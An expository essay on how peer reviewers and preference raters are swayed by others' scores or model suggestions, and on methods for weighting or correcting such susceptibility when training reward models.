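The experiment that comes closest to measuring a social weight involved research proposals, with no rebuttal. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw made-up scores attributed to other reviewers, while a control group saw none. The researchers randomly placed the made-up scores above or below the reviewer's own, except at the ends of the scale. Reviewers who saw scores changed their own 47% of the time, and *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) notes that all but one of roughly 185 changes were towards the scores shown. The reviewers received no arguments or new facts about the proposal, so other people's scores alone can sway experts.

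The medical reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. At ICLR, by contrast, reviewers often raised low outliers and hardly ever lowered high ones. The comparison is loose, because the ICLR figures sort scores by their distance from the other reviewers' scores, while the medical figures sort them by their place on the scale. Still, if seeing scores alone makes experts more negative, something else must be driving the increases at ICLR. The rebuttal is the obvious candidate, since authors argue only in favour of their paper.

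Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether the first person to speak sways the discussion. They chose 1,544 ICML papers that looked borderline and on which reviewers disagreed. For a random half, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the rest, they reversed the order. The requests worked fairly well, with openers' initial scores averaging 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a six-point scale. Yet the conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average scores rose by 0.01 in both groups.

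Stelmakh and colleagues found no evidence of herding, but they tested only a narrow form of it. Every reviewer could read all the reviews before the discussion opened, so the experiment tested the effect of who spoke first, not the effect of seeing other reviewers' scores. Scores converged by about the same amount in both groups. The reviewers who opened the discussion moved their scores roughly a fifth to a quarter of the way towards the average first score, which could reflect the other reviews, the rebuttal or regression to the mean.

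A reviewer might also leave her score unchanged because she is anchored to it. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) examined this with 108 computer science researchers, each of whom reviewed the same invented paper in a video call. Half saw its main result as an animated graph that ended in a large improvement. The other half saw the graph frozen on its first frame, where the improvement was tiny. After this second group submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working graph and invited them to revise.

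On a ten-point scale, the reviewers with the frozen graph gave an average of 5.52 at first and 5.91 after revising, compared with 6.04 from those who saw the working graph from the start. Their scores for the paper's evidence rose to match the other group's. Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring, though with 54 people in each group they could have missed a moderate effect. The fault also gave reviewers an easy excuse to change their minds, whereas in a real rebuttal a reviewer may have to admit that she misread the paper.

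After seeing a much stronger result, only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score, and 22 changed their score for the evidence. Yet the group as a whole ended up about where it should have been. Some of the reviewers who kept their scores would presumably have given the correct version the same score, so an unchanged score after a good rebuttal is weak evidence of stubbornness.

In the largest randomised study, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive comments from a system of language models. The system pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It had no access to the reviewers' scores, and it didn't suggest new ones or reveal what other reviewers thought. Reviewers rewrote 27% of the reviews that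 received feedback and 9% of those in the control group. Scores changed by the same amount on average in both groups, though a slightly larger share of reviewers in the feedback group edited at least one score (8.1% against 7.5% before the rebuttal, and 31.7% against 30.6% during it).

The feedback contained no one else's opinion of the paper, so Thakkar and colleagues' result provides little evidence about how much other people sway reviewers. It does show that reviewers can take outside comments seriously without changing their scores, a response that a social weight calculated from scores would miss.

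### Why these records don't yield a social weight

Suppose a reviewer gives a paper 6 while the others average 5. The authors add a convincing experiment, and she raises her score to 8. Her social weight is (8 − 6) / (5 − 6) = −2, as if she had moved away from the group in response to their scores. Another reviewer gives 3 where the others average 6, reads an equally convincing reply and moves to 6. The second reviewer's weight is 1, which looks like complete conformity. Both may have ignored the other reviewers and responded only to the authors.

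The effect of the rebuttal depends on what each reviewer objected to, so a project can't subtract the same amount for everyone. The paper may also improve between the two scores, so the revised score can be an accurate judgment of a different text. The other reviewers are revising their scores too. If a reviewer starts with the same score as her colleagues and raises it when they raise theirs, her weight is undefined because the initial gap is zero.

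Kargaran and colleagues note that area chairs often explicitly encourage consensus, especially when scores are far apart and no new reviewer is available. Whether a reviewer changes her score may therefore depend on whether her area chair asked her to.

ICLR's scale also limited small changes. From 2023 to 2025 the options were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a reviewer who wanted to raise a 6 slightly had to either keep it or jump to 8.

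Even with cleaner scores, there would be far too few per person to give each reviewer a reliable weight. The reviews that Gao and colleagues analysed include 3,875 first reviews by 1,213 people, or about three each. The ICLR data that Arbuzov and colleagues used don't identify reviewers, so nobody can link one person's revisions across papers or years.

A conference could fix much of this by collecting one more score. After the first round, it could show a random half of the reviewers only the rebuttal and the other half only the other reviews, ask everyone for an updated score, and then show them the rest. Comparing the halves would separate the average effect of the rebuttal from that of the other reviews, though estimating a weight for each reviewer would still require many papers per reviewer. Gao and colleagues make the simpler proposal of hiding the reviews from other reviewers altogether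 and letting the area chair weigh them. This would keep the reviewers' scores independent, but the conference could no longer measure how far other reviews sway each reviewer.

ICLR's timestamps may already contain a partial substitute. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers made many score changes, mostly increases, within an hour of the reviews' release, when hardly any author could have replied. Those early changes are more likely to be responses to the other reviews, although some may be late corrections.

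### Giving resistant reviewers more weight

If much of the convergence is empty, as in the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, reviewers who hold their ground preserve information that the final scores lose, which is a reason to give them more weight. But a conference that did this using its existing records would mostly reward reviewers who stayed silent. In the 2025 data that Kargaran and colleagues collected, reviewers had taken part in the discussion with authors for 87% of the scores they raised, but for only 39% of the scores they kept. Some of the silent reviewers had nothing to answer, because authors had replied to only 66% of the unchanged reviews. Others may have read the reply carefully and disagreed, but a rule based on scores alone can't distinguish them from reviewers who never came back.

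A reviewer might give a paper 3 because she thinks it omits a standard comparison, while the others average 6. The rebuttal points to the table where the comparison appears. If she checks and moves to 6, her social weight is 1 and she loses influence over later decisions. If she never opens the rebuttal, her weight is 0, and she counts as the most independent judge of the paper. As with inattentive raters, a sensible rule would have to include a check on whether reviewers correct a score after authors have shown a plain factual mistake. Area chairs could flag such cases, although the experiment with the frozen graph suggests that not every flagged case should change the score.

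The medical experiment suggests that giving more weight to reviewers who resist changing their scores would also shift influence towards very highly cited scientists and towards men. Very highly cited reviewers changed their scores 24% less often than others, and women changed theirs 13% more often than men, with a larger difference in fields dominated by men. The shift might be defensible if the reviewers who gained influence were also more accurate, but the experiment had no measure of which proposals were good. Reviewers who give very low scores would gain influence too, because they seldom raised them. Teplitskiy and colleagues warn that this reluctance already favours cautious proposals over risky ones that attract both very high and very low scores. Giving these reviewers extra weight would make the problem worse.

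Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education that taking other opinions into account is generally good, especially when they come from serious experts, but he was concerned that some groups do it more than others. If reviewers knew that changing a score would reduce their influence, fewer would change one, and authors would have little reason to write a rebuttal.

When reviewers' scores converge without good reason, a safer response is to keep everyone's first scores and give them to the area chair alongside the final ones. The funding competition in the medical experiment based its awards on the first scores alone, because reviewers had revised their scores in response to invented opinions. At an ordinary conference, using only the first scores would also discard the corrections reviewers made because of the rebuttal.

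### When only the consensus is kept

Projects that evaluate AI models often settle raters' disagreements by discussion or adjudication and then store a single label. If three raters judged an item, nobody can later find out whether all three chose that label from the start or two of them gave way to the third. Peer review data, by contrast, sometimes contain both the original and the revised scores.

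Some review datasets have the same gap, and it affects model evaluations. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) tested how well language models could predict a reviewer's score from the text of her review. Measured against the scores reviewers gave before the rebuttal, Qwen3.5-27B did best. With the scores from after the rebuttal, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B overtook it, and the models' performance looked better than it should have. The review text came from before the rebuttal, so the later scores partly reflected information the models weren't given. An evaluation that pairs raters' original comments with an adjudicated label could have the same problem.

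Agreement after a discussion is also a poor guide to reliability. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussion made the members of each pair agree more with each other, but not with reviewers in other pairs.

This matters for labels because panels that reach complete agreement can still differ in accuracy. Suppose three raters each judge an answer correctly 80% of the time and make independent errors. If they settle disagreements by majority vote, the agreed label is right 89.6% of the time. If the most assertive rater always wins, and is no more accurate than the others, the label is right only 80% of the time. Having a second panel of the same kind label the same answers would reveal the difference, because two majority-vote panels would agree on 81% of the answers and two panels led by their most assertive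 member on 68%. Researchers who kept only the consensus labels can still run this check by sending a sample of items to new raters. If they also kept the first labels, they can see how often discussion overturned a majority and, on items with known answers, whether the change was correct.

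## Turning susceptibility into weights for a reward model

How a project should use raters' susceptibility depends on which answers it kept. If it stored the answers raters gave before seeing anyone else's, it can train the reward model on those. Susceptibility then matters only as a possible sign of accuracy, and the evidence for that is mixed. If the project has only answers that raters gave after seeing other people's, each one mixes the rater's own judgment with the answers she saw. The project then has to give more susceptible raters less weight, or estimate the influence and remove it.

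Mixing up these two situations can waste good data. A rater who usually gives way to colleagues may still have given excellent first answers. If a project has those answers, discounting her doesn't help unless people who give way are also less accurate to begin with.

### Removing a bias from scores

Suppose raters score a model's answer after seeing a suggested score that is too high by b. Half of them have a social weight w of 0.1 and half have 0.8, and the project keeps only the revised scores. Each revised score then contains w·b of the bias. The bias left in the average is

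equal weights: (0.1 + 0.8) / 2 · b = 0.45b

weights of 1 − w: (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2) · b = 0.23b

resistant half only: 0.1b

A project that knows each rater's weight and the suggested score can also try to undo the shift:

first answer = (revised answer − w × suggested score) / (1 − w)

This removes the bias but adds noise. When w = 0.8, a rater's own opinion makes up only a fifth of her revised score. Dividing by 0.2 to recover that opinion multiplies the error variance of her revised score by 25. Part of that increase only restores the natural spread of her first answers, but the rest magnifies any rounding or wavering when she revised.

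The table assumes 20 raters whose first answers have independent errors with a variance of 1, and who add a further error with a variance of 0.04 when they revise.

| Method | Bias left | Variance | Average squared error if b = 1 | Average squared error if b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, equal weights | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Revised answers, equal weights | 0.45b | 0.023 | 0.226 | 0.031 |
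| Revised answers, weights of 1 − w | 0.23b | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| Revised answers, resistant half only | 0.1b | 0.085 | 0.095 | 0.085 |
| Revised answers, shift undone | 0 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.076 |

Every correction helps when the suggestion is badly wrong, and undoing the shift works best if the first answers are unavailable. But when the suggestion is nearly right, the plain average of revised answers is more accurate than every alternative, including the first answers, because the suggestion was better than most people's own opinions.

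A reward model, however, learns from many items. If 20 items of the same kind share the bias and the other errors are independent, the variances fall to a twentieth but the squared bias doesn't change. With b = 0.2, the average squared error is 0.009 for the plain average and 0.004 after undoing the shift. So a small bias is worth removing if it recurs, for instance because the suggesting model always favours long answers. If the suggestions are wrong in a different direction each time, it may be better not to undo the shift.

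Undoing the shift also requires good estimates of w. If a rater's true weight is 0.8 and the project estimates 0.7, a third of the bias b remains in her recovered answer. If it estimates 0.9, the recovered answer is off by b in the opposite direction, which is worse than no correction. Shrinkage reduces such errors, but discounting highly susceptible raters' answers seems safer than reconstructing them.

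### Weighting raters in the Bradley-Terry loss

For preference labels, let w be the share of pairs on which the suggestion decides the rater's label. Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally good, so raters would split evenly without a suggestion, but the suggestion is always A. Raters with w = 0.1 then choose A 55% of the time, and raters with w = 0.8 choose it 90% of the time.

The simplest correction multiplies each label's contribution to the training loss by a weight v for the rater who gave it:

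loss = −Σ v · ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

With equal weights, A wins 72.5% of the labels and the fitted reward gap is 0.97, although the true gap is zero. Weights of 1 − w reduce the gap to 0.46, and keeping only the resistant half reduces it to 0.20. The same weights can multiply each comparison's loss in direct preference optimization.

The remaining gap may matter more than its size suggests, because later training amplifies it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the formula for an ideally trained model, in which a spurious gap Δr multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ is 0.2, the three gaps multiply the odds by about 127, 10 and 2.7. Real training stops short of the ideal, but the calculation shows why halving a bias in the labels may not be enough.

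A weight outside the logarithm makes a rater count for less without changing how the model interprets her labels. If she were the only rater, it would make no difference at all. A different approach puts a number k inside the formula, as Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(k·(r_A − r_B))

The researchers let k range from −1 to 1. A rater with k = 1 follows the usual formula, one with k = 0 answers at random, and one with a negative k tends to choose the worse answer. If a rater with k = 0.5 chooses A three times in four, the fitted gap is 2.2, compared with 1.1 for a rater with k = 1, because the noise in her labels makes A's advantage look smaller than it is. Doubling every score and halving every k would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fix the scale of the scores after each round of fitting.

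This k measures how closely a rater's labels follow the scores, so someone who copies a poor suggestion and someone who clicks at random can get the same k. Telling them apart requires a record of what each rater saw.

### Adding a term for the suggestion

A project that has such a record can add an exposure term to the formula:

P(A) = sigmoid(k·(r_A − r_B) + g·s)

Here s is 1 if the form suggested A, −1 if it suggested B, and 0 if it suggested nothing. The number g is the rater's susceptibility on the log-odds scale, so its values differ from those of w. After training, the project sets s to 0 and uses only the scores r.

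The rater in the earlier example chooses A on 70% of pairs when the form suggests A and on 50% when it suggests B, so her log-odds of choosing A are 0.85 and 0. If the pairs are about equally hard, k·(r_A − r_B) and g are both 0.42. With s set to 0, the model predicts that she would choose A 60% of the time without a suggestion.

Researchers already use this approach for other biases. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) applies it to an automatic benchmark on which a language model judges answers and tends to prefer long ones. It fits the judge's verdicts with terms for the model that gave the answer, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then sets the length term to zero. Before the correction, asking one version of GPT-4 to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. After it, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The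 correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and a ranking based on people's votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes a similar adjustment for style on the platform where people cast those votes.

For individual raters, the closest precedent is factorBT, which Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*. It assumes that a rater judges the two items on some share of comparisons and reacts to irrelevant features of the task on the rest. The features in their examples include an item's position on the screen and the design of its background, but a suggestion would fit the formula equally well:

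P(A) = q·sigmoid(r_A − r_B) + (1 − q)·sigmoid(g·s)

In this version, q is the share of comparisons that the rater judges on their merits. The model can therefore learn from a biased rater's unbiased labels, which a project would lose by removing her. Bugakova and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model, CrowdBT, which estimates only how often a rater reports the true preference instead of its opposite. CrowdBT treats a biased rater as if she were guessing, so it learns almost nothing from her.

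The two exposure models differ in how suggestions affect easy pairs. With the additive term and g = 1, a wrong suggestion lowers a rater's chance of choosing the better answer from 50% to 27% on a close pair, but only from 95% to 87% on an easy one. If she instead copies the suggestion on a fifth of all pairs, her chance on the easy pair drops to 76%. The additive model probably suits people who use suggestions to settle doubts, and the mixture suits people who accept pre-filled forms without reading them. A project can choose between the models by checking how often raters follow wrong suggestions on easy pairs.

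### Which data identify the exposure term

Neither version can separate influence from quality if every rater sees the same suggestion on a given pair. In the additive formula, subtracting c·s from every reward gap and adding k·c to every rater's g leaves all the predictions unchanged, for any number c. So we can't tell from the labels whether people chose A because it was better or because the form suggested it. We can still estimate how raters differ in susceptibility, but not their average susceptibility.

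The remedy is to vary the suggestion on comparable pairs. The cleanest way is to choose it at random, as in the method for measuring susceptibility without a first answer. A project that doesn't want to show random suggestions can hide the real ones from a random share of raters, so that some people judge each pair with s = 0. Statisticians call this need for variation positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains that estimating how length affects a model's win rate requires both long and short answers from that model. Here, raters need to see different suggestions on every important kind of pair. If the suggestion is always the longer answer, a preference for length looks the same as deference to the suggestion.

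Penalizing large values of g makes the estimates more stable, but it also affects whether ambiguous differences are attributed to quality or to the suggestion. Dubois and colleagues penalized the length term so that ambiguous differences would be attributed to quality. This stopped developers from cheating by cutting short the answers their model was bad at, so that the correction would attribute the poor results to length. Penalizing g the same way would leave some of the suggestion's influence in the reward scores, so it is better to shrink each rater's g towards the average of all raters than towards zero.

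Even when the model is well estimated, setting s to 0 predicts what raters would have said alone, including mistakes that a good suggestion had corrected. This is usually desirable for matters of taste, but for factual errors it may be better to check the facts than to reconstruct what raters believed before they saw the suggestion.

### Weights from agreement and gold items

Projects that weight raters usually weight them by estimated accuracy. The most direct way to measure accuracy is with gold items, whose right answers the project knows. Without gold items, projects usually use a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater gives each answer when a particular label is correct. It then recomputes the true labels, giving more weight to accurate raters, and repeats both steps until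 the estimates settle. With two possible answers that are equally common and equally easy to recognize, a rater who is right with probability q gets a weight of ln(q / (1 − q)). One rater who is right 90% of the time then outvotes five who are right 60% of the time.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to preference training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. One of their datasets, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. They inferred the preferred answer in each pair, dropped pairs that came out as ties, and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained this way won 46.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by a language model, up from 43.7% with ordinary direct preference optimization. With a Qwen model, the win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, although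 most other results in the paper improved.

It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from knowing which raters are reliable. The method classed 29% of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for a plain average of the votes, leaving about a fifth fewer pairs for training. Removing contested pairs may itself help, though a simpler filter based on raters' stated confidence helped less. The method also improved most results on HelpSteer2, a dataset without rater identities, where Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as a separate rater. They found systematic differences between the positions, but these may not correspond to individuals. On MultiPref, the lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to raters who gave very few labels.

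Shejole and colleagues found that weighting raters makes little difference when most are competent. They used 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older. A plain Bradley-Terry model ranked 79.01% of pairs correctly, factorBT 79.16%, CrowdBT 79.17%, and their own method, which estimates k for each of 4,091 raters, 79.21%. The dataset's creators had already used gold items to remove poor raters, which probably left little to correct. On a much smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, CrowdBT did best, with 70.0% against 68.0% for the plain model. When the researchers added artificial raters who clicked at random, favoured one side or deliberately gave wrong answers, the plain model's performance fell much more than that of the models that estimate competence.

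### How agreement can reward herding

The method of Dawid and Skene assumes that once the true label is given, one rater's answer says nothing about another's. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) uses this assumption to derive how often honest raters should agree. For two answers, and raters who are equally accurate on both, it implies

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

where q₁ and q₂ are the two raters' accuracies. With three raters, the three agreement rates are enough to solve for everyone's accuracy.

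Suppose two raters copy a visible suggestion on 80% of pairs and judge the rest alone. The suggestion and their own judgments are each right 70% of the time. A third rater ignores the suggestion and is right 80% of the time. The two copiers agree with each other on 85% of pairs, and each agrees with the third rater on 62%. Solving the equations gives an estimated accuracy of 92% for each copier and 64% for the third rater. Each copier then gets about four times the weight of the third rater, who is actually the most accurate.

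Huang and colleagues' second step would strengthen this effect. With five equally reliable raters and a scaling coefficient of 1, their weighting gives a weight of 0.51 to a pair with a 3–2 split and 0.88 to a unanimous pair. If a suggestion persuades the two dissenters, the pair's influence on training rises by about 70%, although no one has added any independent information.

Cruder rules based on agreement can also fail to separate expert raters from mediocre ones. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a rule that adjusts a rater's weight in fixed steps, up to a cap, depending on whether they agree with the consensus. The median weight reached the cap for both groups, because anyone who agrees more often than not eventually reaches it. Dawid and Skene's method was 3.9 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate than this rule at recovering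 the true labels. However, the simulated raters voted independently, as Dawid and Skene's method assumes.

Weighting single comparisons instead of raters doesn't avoid the problem. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reduces the weight of a label when the fitted model strongly contradicts it, and can even reverse the label. Its guarantees require the first fit to point in the right direction. If most raters followed the same biased suggestion, the first fit learns the bias, and the labels that contradict it may come from the raters who resisted. The paper also proves that when half of all labels are reversed, even the best possible test that uses the true reward gap d misjudges whether a given label was reversed with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|). This is 27% for a gap of 1 and 12% for a gap of 2. A rater's susceptibility is easier to estimate because the estimate draws on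 many labels.

If a project uses agreement between raters at all, it should calculate it from their first answers. If it has only later answers, it can at least stop groups of similar raters from gaining influence through their numbers. *Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (2023) describes weights that give each group of raters with similar answering patterns equal influence, regardless of its size. In the example, the two copiers would share one vote. These weights would also discount two experts who agree because they are both right, so it is best to reserve them for groups whose members saw the same suggestion or worked together.

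Gold items avoid the circularity, but only if raters answer them alone. A rater who always copies a model that is right 90% of the time will score 90% on gold items that come with the model's suggestions. It also takes about 150 gold items per person to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a rater who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time. Gold items are hardest to write for questions of taste and value, where susceptibility may be the only thing a project can measure.

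### Choosing raters changes the labels

Any rule for weighting raters can shift the average judgment as well as reduce noise. Ghafouri and colleagues show this for consistency, using data from about 100 people who rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. They divided the variance of a rater's scores within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance they would expect from random sets of that rater's scores. They counted raters with lower ratios as more consistent.

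Besides the 18.6% of majority verdicts that flipped, the paper reports that filtering out inconsistent raters moved average ratings by 13.2 points. However, 13.2 points is the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of raters, who found the prompts more harmful, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points, which is still a considerable change in how strict the labels are.

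The 18.6% may also overstate the effect of filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The total of 28 would be about 18.6% if there were 150 prompts. If the figure came from this sum, keeping only the more consistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts. Some close verdicts would change with any change of raters, and repeating the exercise with random halves would show how many.

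It is also unclear whether the consistent raters were better. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who scores a mild prompt about self-harm low and an extreme one high may look inconsistent when she is only distinguishing between degrees of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model.

The same could happen with susceptibility. If resistant raters are stricter, blunter or fonder of short answers than others, weighting by resistance will build those tendencies into the reward model. Before using the weights, a project team should apply them to a set of unassisted first answers and see which verdicts change. If the changes all go in one direction, the team needs a reason to believe that direction is right.

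### Careless raters, gaming and lost views

An inattentive rater who never revises would get full weight under the 1 − w rule. One fix is to multiply by a measure of accuracy:

v = (1 − w)·(2q − 1)

where q is her accuracy on gold items that she answers alone. A random clicker has q = 0.5 and gets no weight, while a rater with w = 0.4 and q = 0.8 gets 0.36. The exposure model handles this case by itself, because a random clicker gets a k near 0 even if her g is also 0. Raters who habitually contradict suggestions have a negative w, so the 1 − w rule would give them more weight than anyone else, although the suggestion influences them as well. Using the absolute value of w avoids this.

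Raters, like reviewers, may stop correcting real mistakes if they know that revising counts against them, especially if low susceptibility brings better pay or more work. A project can reduce this risk by measuring susceptibility on a separate batch, using the measurement only in the analysis, and paying raters for accuracy. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats gold items as a way to motivate raters as well as to test them.

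The mix of suggestions on those items then affects whether a rater earns more by revising her answers. The good rater in the earlier example is right 75% of the time alone, 90% with right suggestions and 60% with wrong ones. If half the suggestions on gold items are wrong, she is right 75% of the time and earns no more than an equally good rater who never revises. If four in five are right, as they might be in normal work, she is right 84% of the time.

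Unequal weights also reduce the amount of information in the dataset. For labels with independent errors of equal size, the effective number is

(Σv)² / Σv²

For 100 raters, half with a weight of 0.9 and half with 0.2, the effective number of raters is 71. Dropping the susceptible half leaves 50. A minimum weight of 0.5 keeps the effective number at 92, but in the worked example with scores it leaves a bias of 0.35b instead of 0.23b. The right minimum depends on how biased the suggestions are and how many labels the project can afford.

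The weights can also change how much each group's views count. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of raters and has an average w of 0.5, against 0.3 for everyone else, perhaps because its members expect to be overruled. Weights of 1 − w reduce the minority's share of the total weight from 20% to 15%. A small group with very firm opinions gains influence. If 10% of raters never change their answers (w = 0) and the others have a w of 0.6, the firm group's share rises from 10% to 22%.

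One remedy is to rescale the weights so that each group keeps its original share of the total and susceptibility affects only how much each rater counts within their group. This requires knowing which group each rater belongs to, and it can't protect raters with minority tastes that no questionnaire records.

Whether the shift is acceptable depends on what raters are for. Coyne argues that gold items and agreement checks suit projects that extend the designers' judgment or gather evidence about facts. They don't suit projects where raters represent a population or have authority to decide, because no outside standard can then show that a dissenting rater is wrong. OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT, which Coyne counts as an example of extension, partly for their agreement with the researchers. Susceptibility weights don't favour agreement with anyone, but they aren't neutral, since they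 favour people who hold firm. If raters are representatives, a project should keep everyone's first answers and count them equally. When only later answers exist, the exposure term is easier to justify than discounting people, because it is meant to recover each person's own view.

### An experiment to compare the weights

Testing susceptibility weights on a reward model would not be especially difficult. A project could recruit 100 raters to label 4,000 pairs of model outputs. For each pair, three randomly chosen raters would answer alone, and three others would answer after seeing a real model's suggestion. Every rater would work under both conditions, on different pairs. This would give 12,000 labels per condition.

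Each rater would also label two separate batches, one of 200 pairs with randomised suggestions to measure susceptibility and one of 100 gold items without suggestions. The researchers would fix the weight formulas before looking at any results, then train the same reward model in seven ways.

| Labels | Weights | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| With suggestions | Equal | Baseline |
| First answers | Equal | Benefit of avoiding exposure |
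| With suggestions | Accuracy on gold items | Usual alternative |
| With suggestions | 1 − w | Effect of discounting susceptible raters |
| With suggestions | 1 − w, shuffled among raters | Effect of unequal weights alone |
| First answers | 1 − w | Whether resistance is a sign of accuracy |
| With suggestions | Equal, with an exposure term | Effect of modelling the influence |

The shuffled weights are an important control. They reduce the effective number of labels by the same amount as the real weights but contain no information about who is susceptible, so the real weights have to outperform them to show that the measurement is useful.

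The held-out items should include pairs with a checkable answer, such as programs that pass or fail their tests, and pairs that depend on taste, which a separate panel would judge without suggestions. For the taste pairs, researchers would measure how well the reward model predicts the share of the panel that prefers each answer. They should report results separately for pairs on which the suggesting model is wrong, since an overall average could hide worse performance on them. They should also repeat the training with different random sets of raters, because a few unusual raters could determine the result.

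With 2,500 held-out pairs, the experiment could detect a 2-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two reward models that disagree on a tenth of the pairs. Detecting the 0.2-point gain that Shejole and colleagues found for faces would take about 250,000 pairs, a hundred times as many, if the models disagreed equally often. A gain that small would hardly justify collecting the 20,000 labels needed to measure susceptibility, and the researchers should check how much 20,000 extra first answers would have improved accuracy instead.

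If 1 − w weights help with labels given after a suggestion but not with first answers, resistance protects labels from contamination but isn't a sign of accuracy, and it would be simpler to collect first answers from the start. If the weights help with both, resistant raters probably know something that others don't, and measuring susceptibility could be worthwhile even for a project that never shows raters suggestions during normal work.
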